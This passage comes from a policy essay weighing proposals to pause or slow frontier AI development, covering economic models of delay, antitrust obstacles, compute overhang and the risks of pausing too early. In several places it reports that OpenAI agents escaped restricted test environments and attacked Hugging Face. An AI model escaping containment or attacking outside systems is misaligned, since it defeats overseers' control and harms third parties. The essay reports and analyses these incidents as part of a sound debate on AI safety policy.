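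Even so, these delays fall far short of Amodei's own goal. He wanted a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, but his waiting period would probably provide a few months. Of the measures in the table, only the compute cap comes close to that goal.

Amodei instead defends the six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That is a fair measure of how much ground Anthropic might lose to its competitors, but Anthropic could fall six weeks behind OpenAI without delaying dangerous AI by six weeks.

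A short wait could still help evaluators find problems before a model is widely used inside the company. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, and a waiting period allows testing.

Safety also depends on what companies do with the time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that can take extra compute for safety research either from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In the model, doing this early reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent when the starting risk was lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

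This result goes against Larsen and Dean's proposal, which would give customers much more compute. The result also suggests that a company might reduce risk considerably without slowing down, if safety research turns compute into knowledge at the rate Gan assumes. Nobody has measured that rate well. The starting probabilities are also assumptions, so the model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a catastrophe.

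### Where Amodei and Lifland disagree

Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that an American slowdown could make the risks very small. Amodei does not say this outright, and his plan still includes coordination with China. But Lifland is right that the essay is mostly about American law.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference. Lifland doubts that researchers will know how to align superintelligence with high confidence that soon, even with AI's help, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. No plausible American lead would last that long, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China it was serious about a deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing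 their lead.

Slowing American development by a month might shorten the country's lead over China by less than a month. Lifland and his colleagues argue that a slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models and could steal American methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a bigger advantage than a few months of research. These points support a moderate slowdown at home, but they don't show that the United States could wait for many years on its own, so anyone who shares Lifland's view of alignment has good reason to insist on an international agreement.

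Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about which rule to use. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares capability thresholds to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it builds any model that crosses a threshold.

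Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Evaluators would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on much as before with official approval. Westover would prefer to start now with simpler rules that don't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe. One would forbid companies to use models from the last six months in AI research, and another would cap research compute, possibly at zero.

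Some people at Anthropic also prefer to restrict the use of new models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, would rather block their internal use than move compute away from research. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, replied that caps on research compute are about as good or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a waiting period before deployment has more effect in the long run. They consider the options close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more politically feasible.

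For the next year or so, Westover has the better argument. Thresholds reward good safety work only if evaluators can recognize it, and current tests cannot show that a highly capable model is safe. A compute cap needs auditors who can count chips and classify jobs, which is difficult but much more familiar work. But a cap provides no way to determine when it would be safe to speed up again. Larsen and Dean say a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

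### Could companies agree to slow down?

Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined Altman, Musk and Hassabis in supporting Amodei's September essay, according to Parekh, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. But a public statement is easy to make, and each company has a reason to keep going until the others have stopped. The obvious solution would be for the companies to agree on a common speed.

In the United States, an agreement among the leading AI companies to slow their research could be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then get less for their money. If the companies all slowed down together, each could save money without falling behind, and subscribers would wait longer for better products.

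Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made this argument in a September 18 lawsuit, which Huamani (2026) describes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent other paying users across the country, and they allege that the companies coordinated largely through the public statements of September 12. They do not object if a company decides by itself to slow down, or if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

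Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint uses Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. These quotations show that the companies wanted to coordinate, but public statements of support are weaker evidence that they made a deal, particularly since none of the statements set a speed or a date.

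The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as digging a moat, a business term for keeping competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

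The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already covers safety cooperation between competitors or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance.

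Under antitrust law, AI companies should find it fairly easy to defend sharing test methods or warnings about security flaws, since neither reduces competition much. Agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI is much riskier, and pacing depends on such a limit. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law do not need an agreement with each other.

Until Congress acts, companies can safely slow down only if each decides to on its own. On September 26, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a restricted environment. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and has moved, or begun moving, more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

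Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that they jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders always punish caution. Investors might react differently to a longer delay if a competitor used it to take Anthropic's customers.

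Voluntary restraint is also easy to withdraw. In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. According to Parekh, Amodei describes Anthropic's new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

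## What would be lost by slowing down?

Slowing AI would postpone whatever good the delayed systems would have done, including any cures they helped find. About 170,000 people die every day, so even a short delay could lead to many deaths if stronger AI would have prevented them. The size of that loss depends mostly on how many deaths AI could prevent and how much safer a delay would make it. Nobody has measured either, but simple models show which assumptions matter most.

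### The case against delay

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that accelerating AI would benefit people alive today. He expects it to bring them better medicine, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He also notes that nearly every account of how AI could kill everyone assumes that it would be extraordinarily capable. In Yudkowsky's scenario, for example, AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living things. Barnett argues that technology this advanced could also cure aging, so anyone who takes the danger seriously has to consider the benefits as well.

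The economic argument depends on what kind of invention AI is. Will Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, notes that inventions like the light bulb raise output as people adopt them and then stop adding to growth, while a few inventions speed up discovery itself. If AI speeds up discovery, a delay also holds up everything those discoveries would have led to. Suppose that AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. A country that got it a year late would be

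1 − 1.02/1.10 ≈ 7 percent

poorer at every later date. The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880.

Growth of 10 percent is still hypothetical. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Congressional Budget Office began assuming in February 2026 that AI would raise output per worker. If the gains proved temporary, the US government might have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

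The scientific benefits are easier to point to. In a 2026 letter asking AI companies to pause, Senator Sanders cited new viruses that Stanford researchers had made with AI's help. Londoño (*Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, 2026) replied that these viruses attack bacteria, and that they quickly overcame bacteria resistant to a natural virus. Doctors might one day use them against infections that no longer respond to drugs. Londoño also thinks defenders need the best models to find security flaws before attackers do, since a large team of attackers can manage with slightly weaker models.

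Barnett prefers to judge AI by its effects over the coming decades because nobody can predict what will happen over billions of years. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle the matter in favor of speed, because stronger AI might not have saved the people who will die during a delay.

### The light-touch position

Most organized opposition to a halt in the United States comes from people who want light-touch regulation. AEI has published a good deal of it, although the institute takes no official positions (Rinehart, 2025, *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*). In AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), three members of a U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission on AI replied to that year's open letter. They had heard at the Cleveland Clinic how AI could detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and they worried that a pause would delay such advances. They also hoped for cheaper energy.

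Under light-touch regulation, agencies and lawmakers mostly respond after a model has hurt someone, for example by ordering a recall or writing a rule for that problem. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that laws on deceptive business practices, civil rights and defective products already cover AI. In other testimony, he quoted the complaint that "paperwork favors the powerful", because large companies can afford it and small ones cannot.

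Supporters disagree about how much the government should do beyond this. The economics writer James Pethokoukis opposed requiring government approval before release, even after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House (*AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, 2026). By August, he thought fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown after all (*FP! Week In Review #43*, 2026). Some Democrats also oppose slowing down. Representative Sam Liccardo rejected a moratorium on data centers but wanted policies to deal with lost jobs (*Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, 2026).

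In 2026 the Trump administration proposed a national framework for AI, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed because it regulated lightly. Two months later some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026).

The best argument for the light-touch position is that people learn to make a technology safe by using it. Barnett's examples include airplanes, elevators and anesthesia. Koopman and Frazier (2026) argue the same about AI, saying that safety has improved through deployment while the predicted catastrophes have not happened.

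As with boilers and aircraft, that record covers only failures that people could recover from. The argument also gives no reason to go faster. A reader of Barnett's essay replied that sudden change is harder to adapt to than gradual change. If society learns from each generation of models, more time between generations should give it more chance to learn. The argument is good against a halt that would keep new models out of use for decades, but weak against pacing.

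### How much safer would a year have to make us?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* gives 7.67 deaths per 1,000 people in 2025, or roughly 0.75 percent of the population. Suppose that successful AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only people alive now count. With 8 billion people, a one-year delay costs

8 billion × 0.75% = 60 million lives.

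Suppose also that the delay makes a catastrophe that kills everyone less likely. Each percentage point of risk removed saves 80 million lives on average, so the delay saves as many lives as it loses if it cuts the risk by 0.75 points. On these assumptions, waiting a year is worth it if the risk falls from 10 to 9 percent, but not if it falls only to 9.5 percent.

More generally,

required cut in risk = 0.75 points × f / (1 + F),

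where f is the share of deaths that AI would prevent and F is the total weight given to future people, compared with everyone alive today.

| Deaths AI would prevent | Weight of future people | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.75 points |
| One third | None | 0.25 points |
| One tenth | None | 0.075 points |
| All | Same as everyone alive today | 0.375 points |
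| All | Nine times everyone alive today | 0.075 points |
| One tenth | Nine times everyone alive today | 0.0075 points |

The first row strongly favors AI because it assumes that a cure reaches the whole world at once, which no cure does. It also counts all deaths equally. That would be reasonable if AI let everyone live for centuries, since an old person and a child would lose about the same amount by dying too soon to benefit. But suppose AI gave the people it saved only ten more years on average, while a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person. Counted in years of life, the required cut would be 0.75 × 10/40, or about 0.19 points.

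Barnett's own judgments fit the first row. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die of disease and old age during those ten years. That looks high, since at today's death rate about 600 million people would die of all causes. But even 600 million is far more than the 80 million lives that a one-point cut in risk would save in expectation.

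Counting future generations could change the answer completely. In his essay *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that people who settled space could eventually number far more than 10^23. If all of them count, almost any real reduction in the risk of extinction justifies a year's delay. Barnett replies that AI systems that killed humanity would survive and might settle space, so the catastrophe would mean the loss of 8 billion lives rather than 10^23. This reply persuades only people who value an AI civilization about as much as a human one. Those who don't can reject the astronomical numbers and still give their descendants some weight, as in the lower rows.

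Barnett, though, opposes delay mainly because he thinks extinction is very unlikely and waiting would hardly reduce the risk. If he is right about waiting, delay may not achieve even the smallest figures in the table. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which implies that these figures are achievable.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient, but the disease will kill them without it. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today.

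His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. With a risk x of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. These figures have little bearing on a pause, because the alternative in the model is never to build superintelligence at all.

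Bostrom's next model is more useful because it includes the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A cut of 10 percent a year lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent after one year.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
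| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only if the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research is so fast that most of the danger is soon gone.

However, one simplification makes these waits too short. To match 40 remaining years of life, Bostrom gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5 percent. The real figure is about 0.75 percent, because much of the world's population is young. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

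(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. For a cut of 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105. With m₀ at 2.5 percent and m₁ at 1/1,400, people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6 percent, and a starting risk of 20 percent gets there in eight months. With m₀ at 0.75 percent, they should wait until the risk is 6 percent, which takes about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. But the correction turns a brief pause into a long one.

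Bostrom's final advice is to go "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would build superintelligence quickly and then pause before using it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In most of his examples, which rest on assumed rates of progress, the pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He also assumes that researchers could safely keep such a system while they studied it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during that stage.

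The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time left to wait, so they have less reason to be patient than young and comfortable people.

Critics object mainly to what Bostrom leaves out. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that many people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting only their own remaining years leaves out both wishes. Another reader argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom answers that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he does not endorse as the whole truth. He draws no policy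 from the model and lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Americans' spending on safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. If AI raised consumption by 10 percent a year but carried a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, the risk would be equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the gain. If the risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent, which is more than the gain, and people should stop at once.

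As people get richer, they value extra money less and extra life more, so at some point the risk stops being worth taking. The timing depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). A higher γ means a faster fall. If γ is 1 and the yearly risk is 1 percent, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance.

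In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they first use the AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
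| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. Jones finds low values of γ unappealing because they imply that people should accept almost any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Longer life does much more to justify risk, since it is the same kind of good that a catastrophe would destroy.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also extends lives. When γ is 2 and AI offers unlimited wealth but no medical benefit, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more is at stake. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. The increase assumes that people can get those longer lives only by taking the risk now.

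Jones acknowledges that safety research might make it better to wait, but leaves this out of his model. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, does allow for a pause. After finding an error in the original code, Houlden reported in August 2025 that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

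Bostrom and Jones both accept high levels of risk mainly because of AI's potential medical benefits. The case against a delay is therefore much weaker if it rests on lost economic growth than if it rests on the expectation that AI will soon cure diseases.

### Does regulation reduce innovation?

Regulation can reduce innovation. For their 2022 paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 to study the effects of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. After the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced the long-run benefit to users by about a third.

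Nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed, so when fewer were released, people probably missed out on some they would have liked. But the study relies heavily on comparing the market before and after the law, and other changes to Google's store could explain part of the difference. The estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, a 2023 paper by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, examines French labor law, in which many rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. The researchers found that companies just below this size were less likely to file patents, and that they responded to rising demand for their products with less innovation than other companies did. A company that expects to cross the threshold has less to gain from a new idea, because growth would bring new costs. The researchers estimated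 that the rules reduced innovation in France by 5 to 6 percent. Nearly all the loss was in small improvements, while major inventions were hardly affected.

It is too early for a comparable estimate of the EU AI Act's effects, because the European Commission could not enforce the act's duties for frontier developers until August 2026. Opponents of regulation often compare Europe with the United States instead. Thierer told Congress that 18 of the 25 largest AI companies were headquartered in the United States and only two in Europe, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in review*. Europe is behind, but regulation may not be the reason, since American technology companies were already ahead before Europe passed either law and had more investors and a larger single market.

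A limit on frontier models would affect a different industry. The GDPR applied to huge numbers of small developers, many of whom earned little from their apps and could easily abandon them. The few companies that train frontier models spend billions of dollars, so the cost of a risk report is unlikely to drive them out. The French result is more relevant to companies just below a threshold. A developer might keep a training run slightly under 10^25 operations to avoid the AI Act's strictest duties, but a company already far above that figure has no such incentive.

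In another respect, the app study may understate the danger. When one app disappears, users can often find another, but thousands of companies build their products on a handful of frontier models, so a rule that delays those models could hold up many products at once. A halt would go further than either European law, because its purpose is to prevent new frontier models. The two studies are therefore better evidence for cheap, simple rules and exemptions for small companies than for or against a halt.

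### When rules help innovation

Rules can also make people more willing to use a technology. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that many Americans do not trust AI and that only Congress can restore that trust. If they are right, a law could slow model development but speed up the use of models in hospitals and schools, where people are especially afraid of mistakes. Nobody has measured this effect for frontier AI.

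Rules can also change what researchers work on. In a 2016 study of the car industry, Aghion and four colleagues found that higher fuel prices led companies to patent more clean technology and less dirty technology. Similarly, a company that could not release a more capable model until it was safer would have a commercial reason to fund alignment research. But this incentive works only if researchers know how to make progress, and nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, whereas car makers could already build a cleaner engine.

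A serious accident can also hold back a whole field. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal investigators found that the researchers had broken safety rules, and gene therapy lost funding and public support for years. Better enforcement might have saved Gelsinger's life and prevented some of that delay. An AI disaster could set AI back in the same way, on a larger scale, even if people recovered from it, and the public might then demand far stricter rules than those now under discussion.

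### What existing models could still provide

Most proposals for a halt leave existing models in use, so companies could keep building products with them and scientists could keep using them to look for new drugs and materials. The MIRI treaty would also allow AI for narrow purposes.

Barnett doubts that narrow tools would be enough. He expects AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to do much less for human health than general-purpose AI. Medicine also depends on other industries. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because nobody could yet produce liquid helium on a large scale. By the same reasoning, even a much more capable AI would need time to build what its cures required.

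Some of the delay in medicine doesn't depend on how good AI is. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and that a surge of AI-designed drugs could overwhelm it. If regulators already had more drugs than they could examine, getting new ones a year earlier might only lengthen the queue. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, and to use existing data so that trials need fewer volunteers. Some of these methods may need better AI than today's. But any reform that safely cut a year from the process would bring each new drug to patients a year sooner, whether or not anyone trained a stronger model.

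How much people could get from existing models also depends on what the government restricts. Sanders's moratorium on data centers would limit the computing power available to serve customers, including hospitals and laboratories. Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute would leave more computing power for those customers.

Progress with existing models would reduce the losses from a long halt. In Bostrom's model, people who expect to live longer can accept a longer wait. He suggests that if a medical advance cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today would live to benefit from it.

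## Could a halt make AI more dangerous?

Some people who agree that AI could kill everyone still oppose a halt, because they expect it to raise that risk or create another just as bad. Most of their arguments come from the 2023 debate on pausing AI, when GPT-4 was the strongest model on sale, and some have held up better than others.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, written for that debate, Nora Belrose argued that engineers rarely get a complicated system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. During a halt, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on old models, and would gradually stop learning anything new from them. When development resumed, they would face much stronger models with methods tested only on weaker ones.

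Belrose cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so they mostly wrote theory and argued on internet forums. MIRI, which led much of this work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose predicted that a pause would send alignment research into another "winter".

This was a strong argument in 2023. GPT-4 could do little on its own, and Belrose found it hard to imagine how the model could be much better aligned. Researchers now have far more to study. According to Tech Times UK, the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week. Researchers do not need a stronger model to explain that behavior.

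Dwarkesh Patel raised a related objection in his reply to *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026). He argued that pausing right away would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause just before recursive self-improvement took off, to make sure that the models starting it were well monitored, well aligned and "capable enough to align their successors". That last condition is a reason to pause later, since today's models may not be good enough at alignment research and a halt would stop them from improving.

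But a model that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. Patel's pause would therefore have to begin just when companies could gain most from carrying on.

One answer to Patel's question comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, he argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can. Much of the security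 work he wants could be done without stronger models.

Alignment is harder, because a method that works on one model may fail on the next. Suppose, as one participant in an online discussion did, that this happens 25 percent of the time with each new generation. A method tested only on today's models would then have a

0.75^4 ≈ 32 percent

chance of still working four generations later. Testing on every generation would catch the failures, but only after someone had built the model, and one of those failures might be permanent.

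This reasoning favors small steps over either full speed or a long halt followed by a leap. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a similar approach in *We're Not Ready* (2023). Ideally, he wrote, the world would stop until it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, take that step, and stop again if necessary. He thought this could take decades.

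*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, was written by a supporter of a pause who became warier of it after talking to a contributor at Anima Labs. One reply pointed out that a pause would cover only the frontier, so people could go on using and studying existing models. That is enough to justify a halt of a year or two, but if a halt lasted for decades, researchers might well run out of useful experiments, as Belrose feared.

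### The compute overhang

A ban on large training runs does not stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. The computing power that accumulates during a halt, called a compute overhang, could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends.

Suppose that the AI industry's computing power doubles every year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Without a halt, each year's best model is equivalent to one trained with 2 × 3 = 6 times as much compute as the last. After three years the total increase is

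6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times,

but it comes in stages, and people can study each model before the next one arrives. Now suppose that governments ban large training runs for three years and then lift the ban overnight. The first company to use all the new chips and methods could make the whole jump at once.

| What governments stop for three years | Growth in chips | Gain from better methods | Jump when the halt ends |
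|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 8 times | 27 times | 216 times |
| Large runs and growth in the chip supply | None | 27 times | 27 times |
| Large runs and research on methods | 8 times | None | 8 times |
| All three | None | None | None |

Capping chip production makes the jump much smaller, but on these assumptions ideas matter more than chips. This supports restricting research as well as training, as the MIRI treaty does. The data center bill would keep many new chips out of American data centers, though they could pile up in other countries.

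The example probably exaggerates the jump. Researchers would find fewer improvements if they couldn't test them on large models, although Barnett thinks most algorithmic progress comes from small experiments. A company would also need time and money to use so many chips. One participant in the 2023 debate noted that the price of computing was not the main limit on the largest training runs, since nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on one.

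Even with a 216-fold jump, the world would be no further ahead than if it had never stopped, and it would have had three more years for safety research. But it would lose the experience of living with the models in between. Governments could recover some of that experience by lifting the limit gradually. Belrose doubted they would manage that, because countries outside the halt would be catching up and political pressure to end it quickly would build. Existing models would also improve during the halt, since cheaper chips would let them try more answers and check their work.

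The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a halt that covers only training. Restricting chips and research as well would remove most of the overhang, but would have serious drawbacks. One reader of Karnofsky's essay warned that stopping hardware progress for more than ten years would in effect dismantle companies like Nvidia.

### Who would carry on?

If careful developers stop and others don't, a halt leaves AI development to the less careful. Belrose expected the researchers least concerned about safety to take jobs in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad. Karnofsky worried that loopholes would turn the rules into an honor system, with people who feared AI obeying them while the rest raced ahead.

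Governments might also exempt their armed forces from a halt. In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Nick Bostrom warns that this would push work from civilian companies into military projects. The public would know less about the work, the projects would concentrate more on destructive uses, and their alignment work might be less competent.

The main reply is that frontier development is hard to move abroad, because it needs many chips and the United States has far more than China. An American halt would slow frontier development until others caught up, though a secret project might shorten that delay if inspectors failed to find it. Lifland's plan limits the damage, because the United States would resume development if China refused a deal.

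Dangerous models could also reach careless people through theft, with or without a halt, which is why Christiano wants security first. If companies used a pause to improve security, fewer careless people might end up with powerful models.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead over competitors for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, though at present that would take only a few months. A worldwide ban without military exemptions could keep development from moving to other countries or into military programs, but would be much harder to arrange. Both shifts are most likely under a national moratorium that exempts the military, which may also be the easiest kind of halt to pass.

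### Pausing too early

A government that halts AI development while AI still seems harmless may find it harder to do so again. If nothing bad happens, people could conclude that the warnings were exaggerated and refuse a second halt when the danger is real. Karnofsky feared that pause advocates would seem to have "cried wolf".

In 2023, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, above 10 percent if people built advanced AI soon. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once, stopping work on AI chips and algorithms as well as large training runs. But he thought campaigning for this might produce only a partial pause. He guessed that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. But he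 expected that an executive order would do harm if it was poorly enforced and the next president might cancel it.

Karnofsky therefore supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous before its protections are ready. He hoped that people who disagreed about the risk could agree on these conditions, but he wanted regulation to go further. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

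His compromise became less convincing when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The incidents of summer 2026 also gave the public a visible reason for concern that it didn't have in 2023.

Some researchers still think it is too early to pause, including Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode with the tagline "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will rapidly improve itself to far beyond human ability within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent and wants companies to slow down substantially. Waiting for the public to understand the danger makes more sense if Erdil's estimate is right than if Kokotajlo's is.

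Waiting could also make a halt politically harder. Some people want to pause only when AI reaches human level, because they expect AI before then to pose little danger and to help a lot with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that this would be even harder than pausing now. There are good reasons to agree, since by then AI would be worth more to the companies selling it, and businesses and armies might depend on it. Although an early halt risks wasting public support, a late one might face much stronger opposition.

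The timing objection is strongest against a fixed-length pause, like the six months proposed in 2023, because the pause could end before researchers had learned anything important. A moratorium that lasts until certain conditions are met avoids this problem, but it might never end.

### Would a temporary halt become permanent?

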